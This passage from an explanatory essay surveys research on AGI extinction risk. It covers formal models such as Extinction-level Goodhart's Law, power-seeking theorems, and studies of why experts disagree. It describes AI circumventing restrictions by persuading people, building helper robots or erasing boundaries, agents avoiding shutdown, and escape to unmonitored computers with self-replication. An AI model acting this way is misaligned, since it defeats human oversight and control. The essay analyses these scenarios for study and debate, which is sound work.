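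Lohn applies this to a study in which a concerned group put the chance of extinction by AI at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. He shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. For that to be true, the sceptics would have to have a great deal of evidence that no catastrophe will happen, while the concerned group would have to have almost none and admit to being almost wholly ignorant. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest a difference in belief as well, but nobody can tell from the two probabilities alone whether there is one.

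The distinction also clarifies Soares's complaint. Someone who knows nothing about any of six steps and assigns 50% to each will conclude that disaster has a 1.6% chance, so their ignorance looks like confidence that people are safe. Lohn's method would give the same person a belief in disaster of 0 and a plausibility of 100%, which at least makes clear that they don't know.

These tools rest on their own assumptions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence represents ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest represents confidence that there will be no catastrophe, their combined belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules sometimes give strange results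 and that experts may be no better at estimating belief than probability. He advises anyone who asks an expert for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

### A law that science may be unable to test

Another approach is to build a formal model, which means describing an imaginary world exactly and then proving what would happen in it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what such a world would need to contain before people could learn anything about extinction from it.

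Kovarik and colleagues started from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* is the hypothesis that pursuing almost any stated goal to the extreme would kill everyone. The version they discuss covers only unlimited optimisation. It doesn't specify how much optimisation would be too much, or whether any AI could achieve that much, so a person could accept the hypothesis and still think AI safe. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

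They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice says that her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says that it will miss because it is pointing at the Moon's current position and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. Alice and Bob don't need perfect physics to test Bob's argument, but they do need a model that includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the journey time. A model with a stationary Moon would be easier to solve but couldn't test the argument. Even a model with all three features might mislead them if it left out the Moon's width, since the rocket might still hit the edge.

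The argument for the law has four parts, and each requires a model to have a particular feature.

| Part of the argument | What a model needs | A world that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| A1. People can't state their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. | The things people care about are not basic elements of the world. | A game with two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
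| A2. An imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource. | The AI can change or dismantle almost anything. | An online meeting space full of inert furniture |
| A3. Extreme disruption would kill people, who depend on their bodies and environment. | Some outcome represents human extinction. | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
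| A4. Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI. | The AI has at least one of four ways around them. | A copy of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the four ways around a restriction with a robot that must stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside, rub out the chalk, or do something its designers never thought of, such as finding a trick that makes people obey. The argument has three parts that must all be true and a fourth that is true if any one of several alternatives is. This is the mixture of "and" and "or" that complicated the probability estimates.

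A model must also meet two conditions, whatever the argument. Its author must at least have tried to represent reality, and a team of outstanding experts must be able to find strategies in it and prove that they are nearly the best. The real world has every feature in the table, but it doesn't qualify because nobody can solve it. Some versions of poker can be solved, but they leave out possibilities such as taking the poker table apart for materials or wiping out humanity.

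Each feature makes a model harder to solve, so one that has them all may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it. Experiments are not an easy substitute, because a direct test of the law would require building the kind of AI that might kill everyone. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real. Their argument that each necessary feature adds difficulty isn't a proof, and somebody may yet find a simplification, as physicists often have. They also suggest dividing the question into smaller ones. A model of competition for resources, for example, might test A2 without representing happiness.

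### Theorems about power

Researchers have proved theorems about one of these smaller questions, whether agents with very different goals would all seek power. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each one and gives less weight to rewards that come later. They define the power of a state *s* as

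Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience, *V*\* is the highest total reward it can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. E means the average over all the rewards the agent might have, weighted by how likely they are. Power is therefore roughly the agent's ability to get whatever it turns out to want.

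Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers all the same kinds of future as another, and possibly more, it has at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moving toward the larger set of futures tends to be the best choice. For example, suppose a very patient agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of three places. If we assign four different rewards to these four final states in every possible way, switching off is best in a quarter of the assignments and entering the room is best in the rest, so in this sense most agents would avoid being switched off.

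The proof is undisputed, but people disagree about what it implies for real AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that an agent may find something useful without pursuing it, and may pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for catastrophe therefore needs the strong version of instrumental convergence described above. Turner and colleagues conjectured that their results point to agents that gather resources at others' expense, but this isn't part of either theorem.

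Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how someone draws the model. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep, for example, but can never leave. In the example above, nine such states would beat the three places in the room in three quarters of the shuffles, so most agents would choose Dreamland. A defender of the theorem can accept this, but then developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, but then counting states no longer shows that it would avoid being switched off. Carlsmith's premises have a similar problem, because the answer may depend on how many steps he lists.

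Thorstad's deepest objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values it could easily have had. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Developers don't assign an AI's values by shuffling them either. This objection limits what the theorem can show, but it doesn't show that training will produce good values, which is what people worried about AGI risk doubt. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it understood the problem, but much weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do.

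Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to find out what follows if people know nothing about an agent's goals. He supposed that the agent's desires were random and found that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He found no such tendency toward self-preservation, self-improvement or gathering resources, which are also on Bostrom's list.

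The tendencies can be slight. Suppose that an agent must choose between one certain outcome and two coin tosses, each between two further outcomes, and that the values it places on the five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve. The certain outcome will be its favourite option about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. A coin toss is valued at the average of its two outcomes, so it is less often extremely attractive. If there is only one coin toss, the bias disappears. Gallow concluded that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

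*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reached a somewhat more favourable conclusion. Tarsney noted that the earlier theorems assume particular kinds of goals and situations, so he worked with any finite tree of choices and chance events. If one branch offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the branch improves on the other in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to reach it. Survival usually counts as an improvement too, since a surviving agent can still do nothing if it wants to.

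The random goals in these proofs represent people's ignorance about an AI, not how developers make one, so Lohn's distinction between ignorance and chance applies here too. A theorem can show that most possible goals favour an action, but a developer who knows something about how training shapes goals should use that knowledge instead of treating every goal as equally likely.

Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the argument, described above, that agents who violate expected utility theory can lose money for nothing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the assumption that a single overriding goal determines everything else an agent wants, because evolved agents such as humans have no such goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the case for instrumental convergence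 needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, which its defenders have left implicit. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney shows that the mathematics often can't predict what an agent will do, even if the agent fits all of his assumptions. Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and then neither option offers more power in his sense. For example, learning to fly and learning to sail make different things possible, so an observer can't predict which someone will prefer without knowing what they want. The results are more useful if an agent has a good chance of gaining complete or nearly complete power, since that would help it with almost any goal. Whether an AI will ever have such a chance depends on its abilities,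 on human defences and on how many rival systems there are. These are empirical questions, and Carlsmith's fifth premise depends on the answers.

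## Where do people who disagree about AGI risk part ways?

Carlsmith and Soares could see where they disagreed by comparing the probabilities they gave to the same premises. Most people who argue about AGI risk have never written their premises down, so a comparison has to start from what they say. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) draws on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. It uses language models to identify each speaker's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them.

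A September 2026 revision expanded the study to 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. About 76% of these rest on at least one implicit premise. The median argument has five premises, the same number as Bensinger's.

### Five types of premise

Truong and colleagues divide premises into five types: factual (how things are or were), forecast (how things will be), causal (what leads to what), definitional (what a term covers), and evaluative (what is good, bad or justified).

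To find disagreements, the models paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%), the models judged that nobody could. In the other 18%, the speakers only seemed to disagree, for instance because they had different dangers in mind.

The models then looked for "divergences", the points at which two speakers' premises conflict. A divergence is derivative if settling an earlier one would make it disappear, and otherwise it is a root. Suppose two friends disagree about whether the grass will be wet and whether to cancel a picnic, but only because they disagree about whether it will rain. Their disagreement about rain is the root, and the other two are derivative.

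| Type | Example from the interviews | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Making AI systems better makes them more controllable. | 28.7% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually. | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Developers train AI on computers connected to the internet. | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. | 16.6% | 11.1% |
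| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science. | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Factual premises are the most common type but account for less than a fifth of the roots, probably because speakers mention many facts that their opponents have no reason to deny. Forecasts are much rarer but account for more of the roots. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent. When Truong and colleagues allowed for this, causal premises were still between 6 and 17 percentage points more common among the roots than among premises in general.

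Conflicts of value are fairly rare, and some of the evaluative roots aren't about morality, because the study also counts disputes about standards of evidence, such as whether a probability estimate is a good enough reason to act. An adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters also found little conflict of values. The models can find such conflicts in other debates. When the topic was AI and human relationships, 30% of the roots were evaluative. For example, the founder of a chatbot company said that most conversations with its chatbot make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute this, but he preferred human company.

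However, people rarely state their moral premises. In an earlier version of the study, speakers left more than 90% of them implicit, and the models filled in statements such as "Humanity being destroyed is bad." If the models fill in the same ordinary values for both sides, they won't find a moral disagreement. Four speakers counted as optimists because they expected machines to carry life or humanity's legacy beyond Earth, even if biological humans die out. A concerned person could accept that forecast and still consider it a catastrophe.

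### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are about as far apart as two people can be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and LeCun puts it below 1%. On the podcast, LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can manage them through gradual development. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven divergences between them, three of which they classified as roots:

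1. *A forecast.* LeCun expects AI to become as smart as a cat first and then gradually smarter, so that developers can add guardrails along the way. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep improving until it modifies itself, while also coming into contact with malicious people.
2. *A causal claim.* LeCun says that many developers will have powerful AI, so good systems can stop rogue ones. Yampolskiy says that an existential failure leaves no second chance.
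3. *A factual claim.* LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy again answers that there would be no second chance.

The models traced the other four divergences to the first root. Three are about whether guardrails added step by step can last, whether developers can make sure an AI obeys, and whether better AI is more controllable. The fourth is about analogies. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades of small improvements. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, the same comparison Yudkowsky used for his critics' proposals.

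This is much easier to discuss than two long interviews, and Truong and colleagues say that it reduces the disagreement to three specific, researchable questions. But the second and third roots involve the same premise of Yampolskiy's, and might be better treated as the single question of whether humanity could recover from a serious AI failure. The premises in the first root are compatible as stated, because AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself. Settling that root might not remove the derivative divergences. Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be slow and still deny that anyone can guarantee obedience, since he thinks that no method of checking software gives complete certainty.

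Even the two conclusions may be compatible. People cross bridges every day although nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never collapse. If AI has a fixed 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster each year, the chance of a disaster within a century is 63%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the chance within a century is about 1%. Yampolskiy's premise that permanent safety cannot be guaranteed is true in both cases. To get from it to a probability of 99%, he also needs a premise about how large the yearly risk is and whether people can keep reducing it.

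Under Chalmers's method of banning a disputed word, LeCun and Yampolskiy couldn't say "safe" or "control" and would have to say how often they expect AI to fail and how bad the failures would be. The models classified none of the pair's seven divergences as definitional, although LeCun seems to use "safe" to mean "safe enough" and Yampolskiy to mean "certain never to fail". If the models often miss differences like this, verbal disputes are more common than the 4% in the table.

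### How far to trust the results

The earlier version of the study compared the same two interviews with LeCun and Yampolskiy but found a different root disagreement. In that version the models had to choose a single root, and they chose whether people can control AI through design, which they classified as a factual question. The revised version treats much of the dispute about control as a result of other disagreements. The share of arguments with an implicit premise also fell, from 96% to 76%. The procedure therefore affects the answer considerably, especially for a single pair of speakers.

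Two language models worked separately on each step, and a third combined their results. In the existential risk debate, the first two found the same conflict 74% of the time, and both agreed with the final decision about what was a root 72.5% of the time. Agreement isn't proof of accuracy, since similar models can make similar mistakes. Truong and colleagues mention that in earlier research, language models diagnosed the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but blamed differences in causal beliefs too often. If that happened again, the 40.1% figure is too high.

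Two people also checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. But they compared the arguments with model-written summaries, so they couldn't tell whether a summary had left out one of the speaker's reasons. They also didn't check the decisions about which divergences were roots.

The method also can't show what speakers privately think. It assumes that they are trying to be coherent and supplies whatever premises their arguments need. These premises are logical assumptions in Davson-Galle's sense, and the speaker may not believe them. In the earlier version, for example, the models added an implicit premise to LeCun's argument, that AI safety will develop as the safety of other complex technologies did. His comparison with turbojets needs something like this premise, and a critic would be right to question it, but it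 may not be the reason for his confidence.

### What this means for the demand

The study weakens one possible excuse for not stating premises, that informal beliefs can't be written as premises. Hundreds of people talked without preparing a formal argument, and models turned what they said into short chains of premises. A critic can now draft an opponent's argument and ask the opponent to correct it, which takes less effort than writing one from scratch. Bensinger's warning still applies, because the draft will contain the reasons a person gave in conversation but may omit evidence that mattered more to them.

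It is also encouraging that evidence can in principle bear on most of the root premises. About two thirds are causal claims or forecasts, and another fifth are factual claims. Some of the evidence may come too late, though. Researchers can test whether guardrails developed for one model still work on a stronger one, but they can't safely test whether humanity would get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence. People also disagree about what is testable. The investor Marc Andreessen says that arguments for catastrophe contain nothing testable, while Yudkowsky describes how an AI might find security flaws, escape to an unmonitored computer, and improve itself there. They would have to agree on what counts as a test before new evidence could settle their disagreement.

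Sceptics also do not all disagree with the concerned about the same thing. The models sorted the arguments about existential risk into 38 optimistic lines of reasoning and 32 pessimistic ones. Ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Five expected advanced AI to protect humanity from dangers such as engineered diseases. A concerned person would argue with the first group about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and with the second about what it will do.

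### Tools and agents

Field surveyed experts to look for broader patterns. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% researched AI safety. Field adapted Bensinger's idea of "STEM-level AGI" but raised the standard to AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

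The response rate was about 10%, so people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, gives an idea of how unusual a self-selected group can be. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The questions were worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in the meantime, so self-selection probably explains only part of the gap.

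Participants in Field's survey rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and their answers showed two outlooks. In the "controllable tool" outlook, future AI will have no goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" outlook, advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

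The two worldviews that Field calls distinct are patterns among answers, not separate groups of people. The survey links statements with correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many participants also mixed the two worldviews. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

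The outlooks are better understood as summaries of several beliefs than as premises. The tool outlook combines two premises, one about goals and one about turning AI off, with the conclusion that the risks are overstated. A sceptic who used the whole outlook as a premise would be assuming that conclusion. Either premise can also be true without the other. A guide dog has its own drives but does what its owner wants, while a forest fire has no goals and may be impossible to stop.

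Safety researchers and academics gave similar average ratings to the claim that AI will develop drives for self-preservation, 3.7 and 3.4. They differed much more on the claim that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly, which safety researchers rated 1.3 and academics 2.9. These figures are rough because there were only about ten safety researchers, but they suggest that the two groups disagree more about whether people can stay in control than about whether AI will have drives of its own. These two questions are hard to tell apart when the debate is described in terms of "tool" and "agent".

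### Are sceptics just less familiar with the arguments?

The survey also tested whether participants knew certain terms. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Another term was "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of those who knew it well agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

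That may be true of some participants, but worry could also lead people to read about AI safety, or concerned colleagues could teach them both the terms and the worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme. Even if reading does make people more concerned, this doesn't show that they are right. People who know what a "natal chart" is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, just as people who can explain herd immunity are probably more likely to trust vaccines, but only the trust in vaccines is well founded.

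A sceptic could also use the survey to argue the opposite, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Some critics, such as Thorstad and Gallow, also know the safety literature very well.

Choosing at random who reads the arguments is a better test of whether they persuade people. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data couldn't show that the texts had caused it. Field interprets the small changes as a sign that the outlooks are robust. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is little time to reconsider a view that depends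 on many premises.

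## Has long, structured argument brought the two sides closer?

Field's participants spent less than five minutes reading about AGI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has tested what happens when people argue about that risk for weeks.

From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI or other possible threats to humanity. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

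Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the tournament had given participants too little time. Many had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and they also had a dozen other questions to discuss.

### Eight weeks on one question

The Institute ran a smaller study on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

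The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved these concerned participants.

The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

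The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI permanently takes control but leaves billions of people alive would not normally count, so the question was narrower than AGI risk as defined here.

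The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Nearly all the narrowing therefore came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

Most of the six didn't attribute their change of view to the arguments. Three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which isn't a more optimistic forecast, and one gave no reason. The sixth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, the only reason given that might have come from the discussion. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how far these people would have moved if they had only followed the news for those eight weeks.

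### Had they misunderstood each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or disagreed about matters beyond AI.

To test the first explanation, the organisers asked everyone at the end to list the best arguments on both sides. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for catastrophe is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants listed the same three arguments for the sceptics. The sceptics correctly listed the concerned side's arguments as the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the pressure on developers to be careless. One concerned participant gave "Extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument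 for the sceptics and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as one for the concerned. This is the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares over which outcome needs several things to happen together.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because a person can repeat an argument correctly without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The organisers also gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk and sessions with experts who worked on it, so the study is a better test of whether sceptics lack information than of whether concerned participants do.

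### What would change their minds by 2030?

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, in this case questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. A dramatic event makes a poor crux if it is very unlikely, so Rosenberg and colleagues ranked questions by their *value of information*, the average size of the change a person expects the answer to make to their estimate.

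In one example, a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and finds a crux that has a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. This must match her present estimate, because if she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now.

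The size of a change from a credence of *p* to one of *q* is

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log₁₀(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₁₀((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is zero if the credence stays the same. In the example, a "yes" scores 0.054 and a "no" scores 0.0025, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.24. The crux is therefore worth about 5% as much as certainty, roughly the same as the median concerned participant's best question. The median sceptic's best question reached nearly 10%, though sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

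The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can, "in the wild", copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a sceptic whose forecast is 0.2% and a concerned participant whose forecast is 22.9%. If the answer is "yes", the concerned participant rises to 30.5% and the sceptic barely moves, so the gap grows from about 23 points to 30. If the answer is "no", the concerned participant falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19. Combining the two people's forecasts puts the chance of a "yes" at 22%. On average, the answer would narrow the gap by about one point, or 5%.

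The crux would thus narrow the gap between this pair mainly if nothing alarming happens. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a "yes", raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but thought a "yes" had only a 1% chance of happening.

Some of this lack of movement follows from arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would imply a current estimate above 0.1%. The organisers also asked about each crux separately, so several surprising answers together might close more of the gap.

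A single question could in principle do much better. The two people in the earlier example disagreed only about whether AI's capabilities would jump, so the answer to that question would end their disagreement. Nobody in the study found a question that would do the same for them.

Apart from the shared crux, the two sides mostly found different questions informative. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Neel Nanda) would halve their estimates of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability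 of extinction by AI at 5% or more.

If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, so following them need not be tribal loyalty. But when each side relies on people it trusts, these questions make poor shared cruxes.

The two sides could agree on a fact and still disagree about what it meant. The organisers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic gave it 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that the AI was powerful enough to be dangerous.

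### Similar worries, centuries apart

The two sides were closer on longer-term questions. The "bad outcomes" in this table of median forecasts include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10, all caused by AI or its misuse.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
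| At least one bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| At least one between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At least one in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many sceptics weren't complacent about AI. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". They expected very capable AI this century but thought it would take a few hundred more years to displace people. They argued that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median member of the concerned group.

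The two sides agree less than 30% and 40% suggest, because the category is so broad that they could give similar totals while one worried mostly about extinction and the other about misery. On whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, their medians were 0.02% and 12%. Disagreement over whether a few people would survive in remote places doesn't fully explain this gap, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

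### How fast the world changes, and how far to trust an argument

The fourth explanation is that the disagreement is about more than AI. Sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden end to humanity was unlikely. The concerned started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Because humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, the concerned saw little reason to expect people to do well alongside much smarter machines. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a premise that also came up in the podcast interviews. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out or that it would survive.

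They also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Suppose a sceptic can't find a mistake in the case for catastrophe but believes that only one in a hundred such arguments about the future has turned out to be right. She might give its conclusion a probability of about 1%, however carefully her opponent supports each premise. Her opponent could reply that what humans did to mammoths and giant sloths is a more relevant comparison. More facts about AI wouldn't settle which comparison to use, but a study of how often many-step forecasts have come true might help.

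This result is awkward for anyone asking for explicit assumptions. Sceptics rely heavily on the premise that "arguments of this kind rarely come true", yet it appears in no version of the case for ruin, because it is about the argument, not AI. A sceptic who asks for numbered premises should probably state it early, so that the other side knows what better premises can achieve.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the others. It comes mainly from participants' comments, and Rosenberg and colleagues didn't set out to measure outlooks. They reason that if people disagreed only about facts, new facts would change their minds. But they acknowledge that eight weeks of discussion produced few new facts about AI, so the lack of change in participants' views is consistent with a disagreement about either facts or outlooks.

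### How much can 22 people show?

The organisers chose participants for their strong disagreement, so the study can't show how people with moderate views would respond. The sample was also too small to rank most of the cruxes reliably.

The forecasts were unstable. One question was whether AI would cause two deadly disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent an hour on a version of it. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered those estimates because politicians had started taking notice.

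Readers disputed some of the wording. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary considered extinction about one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and thought the emphasis on extinction could be misleading. The reader also asked whether AI would have "displaced humans" if people chose to follow the advice of AIs that served their interests, or gradually merged with machines. Two people who answered 2045 and 2450 when asked when AI would displace humans may have had different events in mind.

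Collaborations between opponents often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some participants valued learning when each side's theory holds. They could learn this by running studies together, but people who disagree about what AGI will have done by 2100 can't settle it with an experiment now.

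### What has happened since

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* identifies the speed of AI progress as the clearest surprise. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

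This counts against the sceptics' assumption of slow change, at least for AI. Over all 38 questions, however, the assumption did well. A rule that predicted no change was at least as accurate as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Clean hydrogen, for instance, stayed much more expensive than either group had expected. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people who made better short-term forecasts didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The short-term results therefore don't yet show whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

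Superforecasters have since revised their expectations about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, first in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' average rises from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halves the gap. Among those who expect AGI this century, the superforecasters' median date is now 2047, slightly sooner than the experts' 2050.

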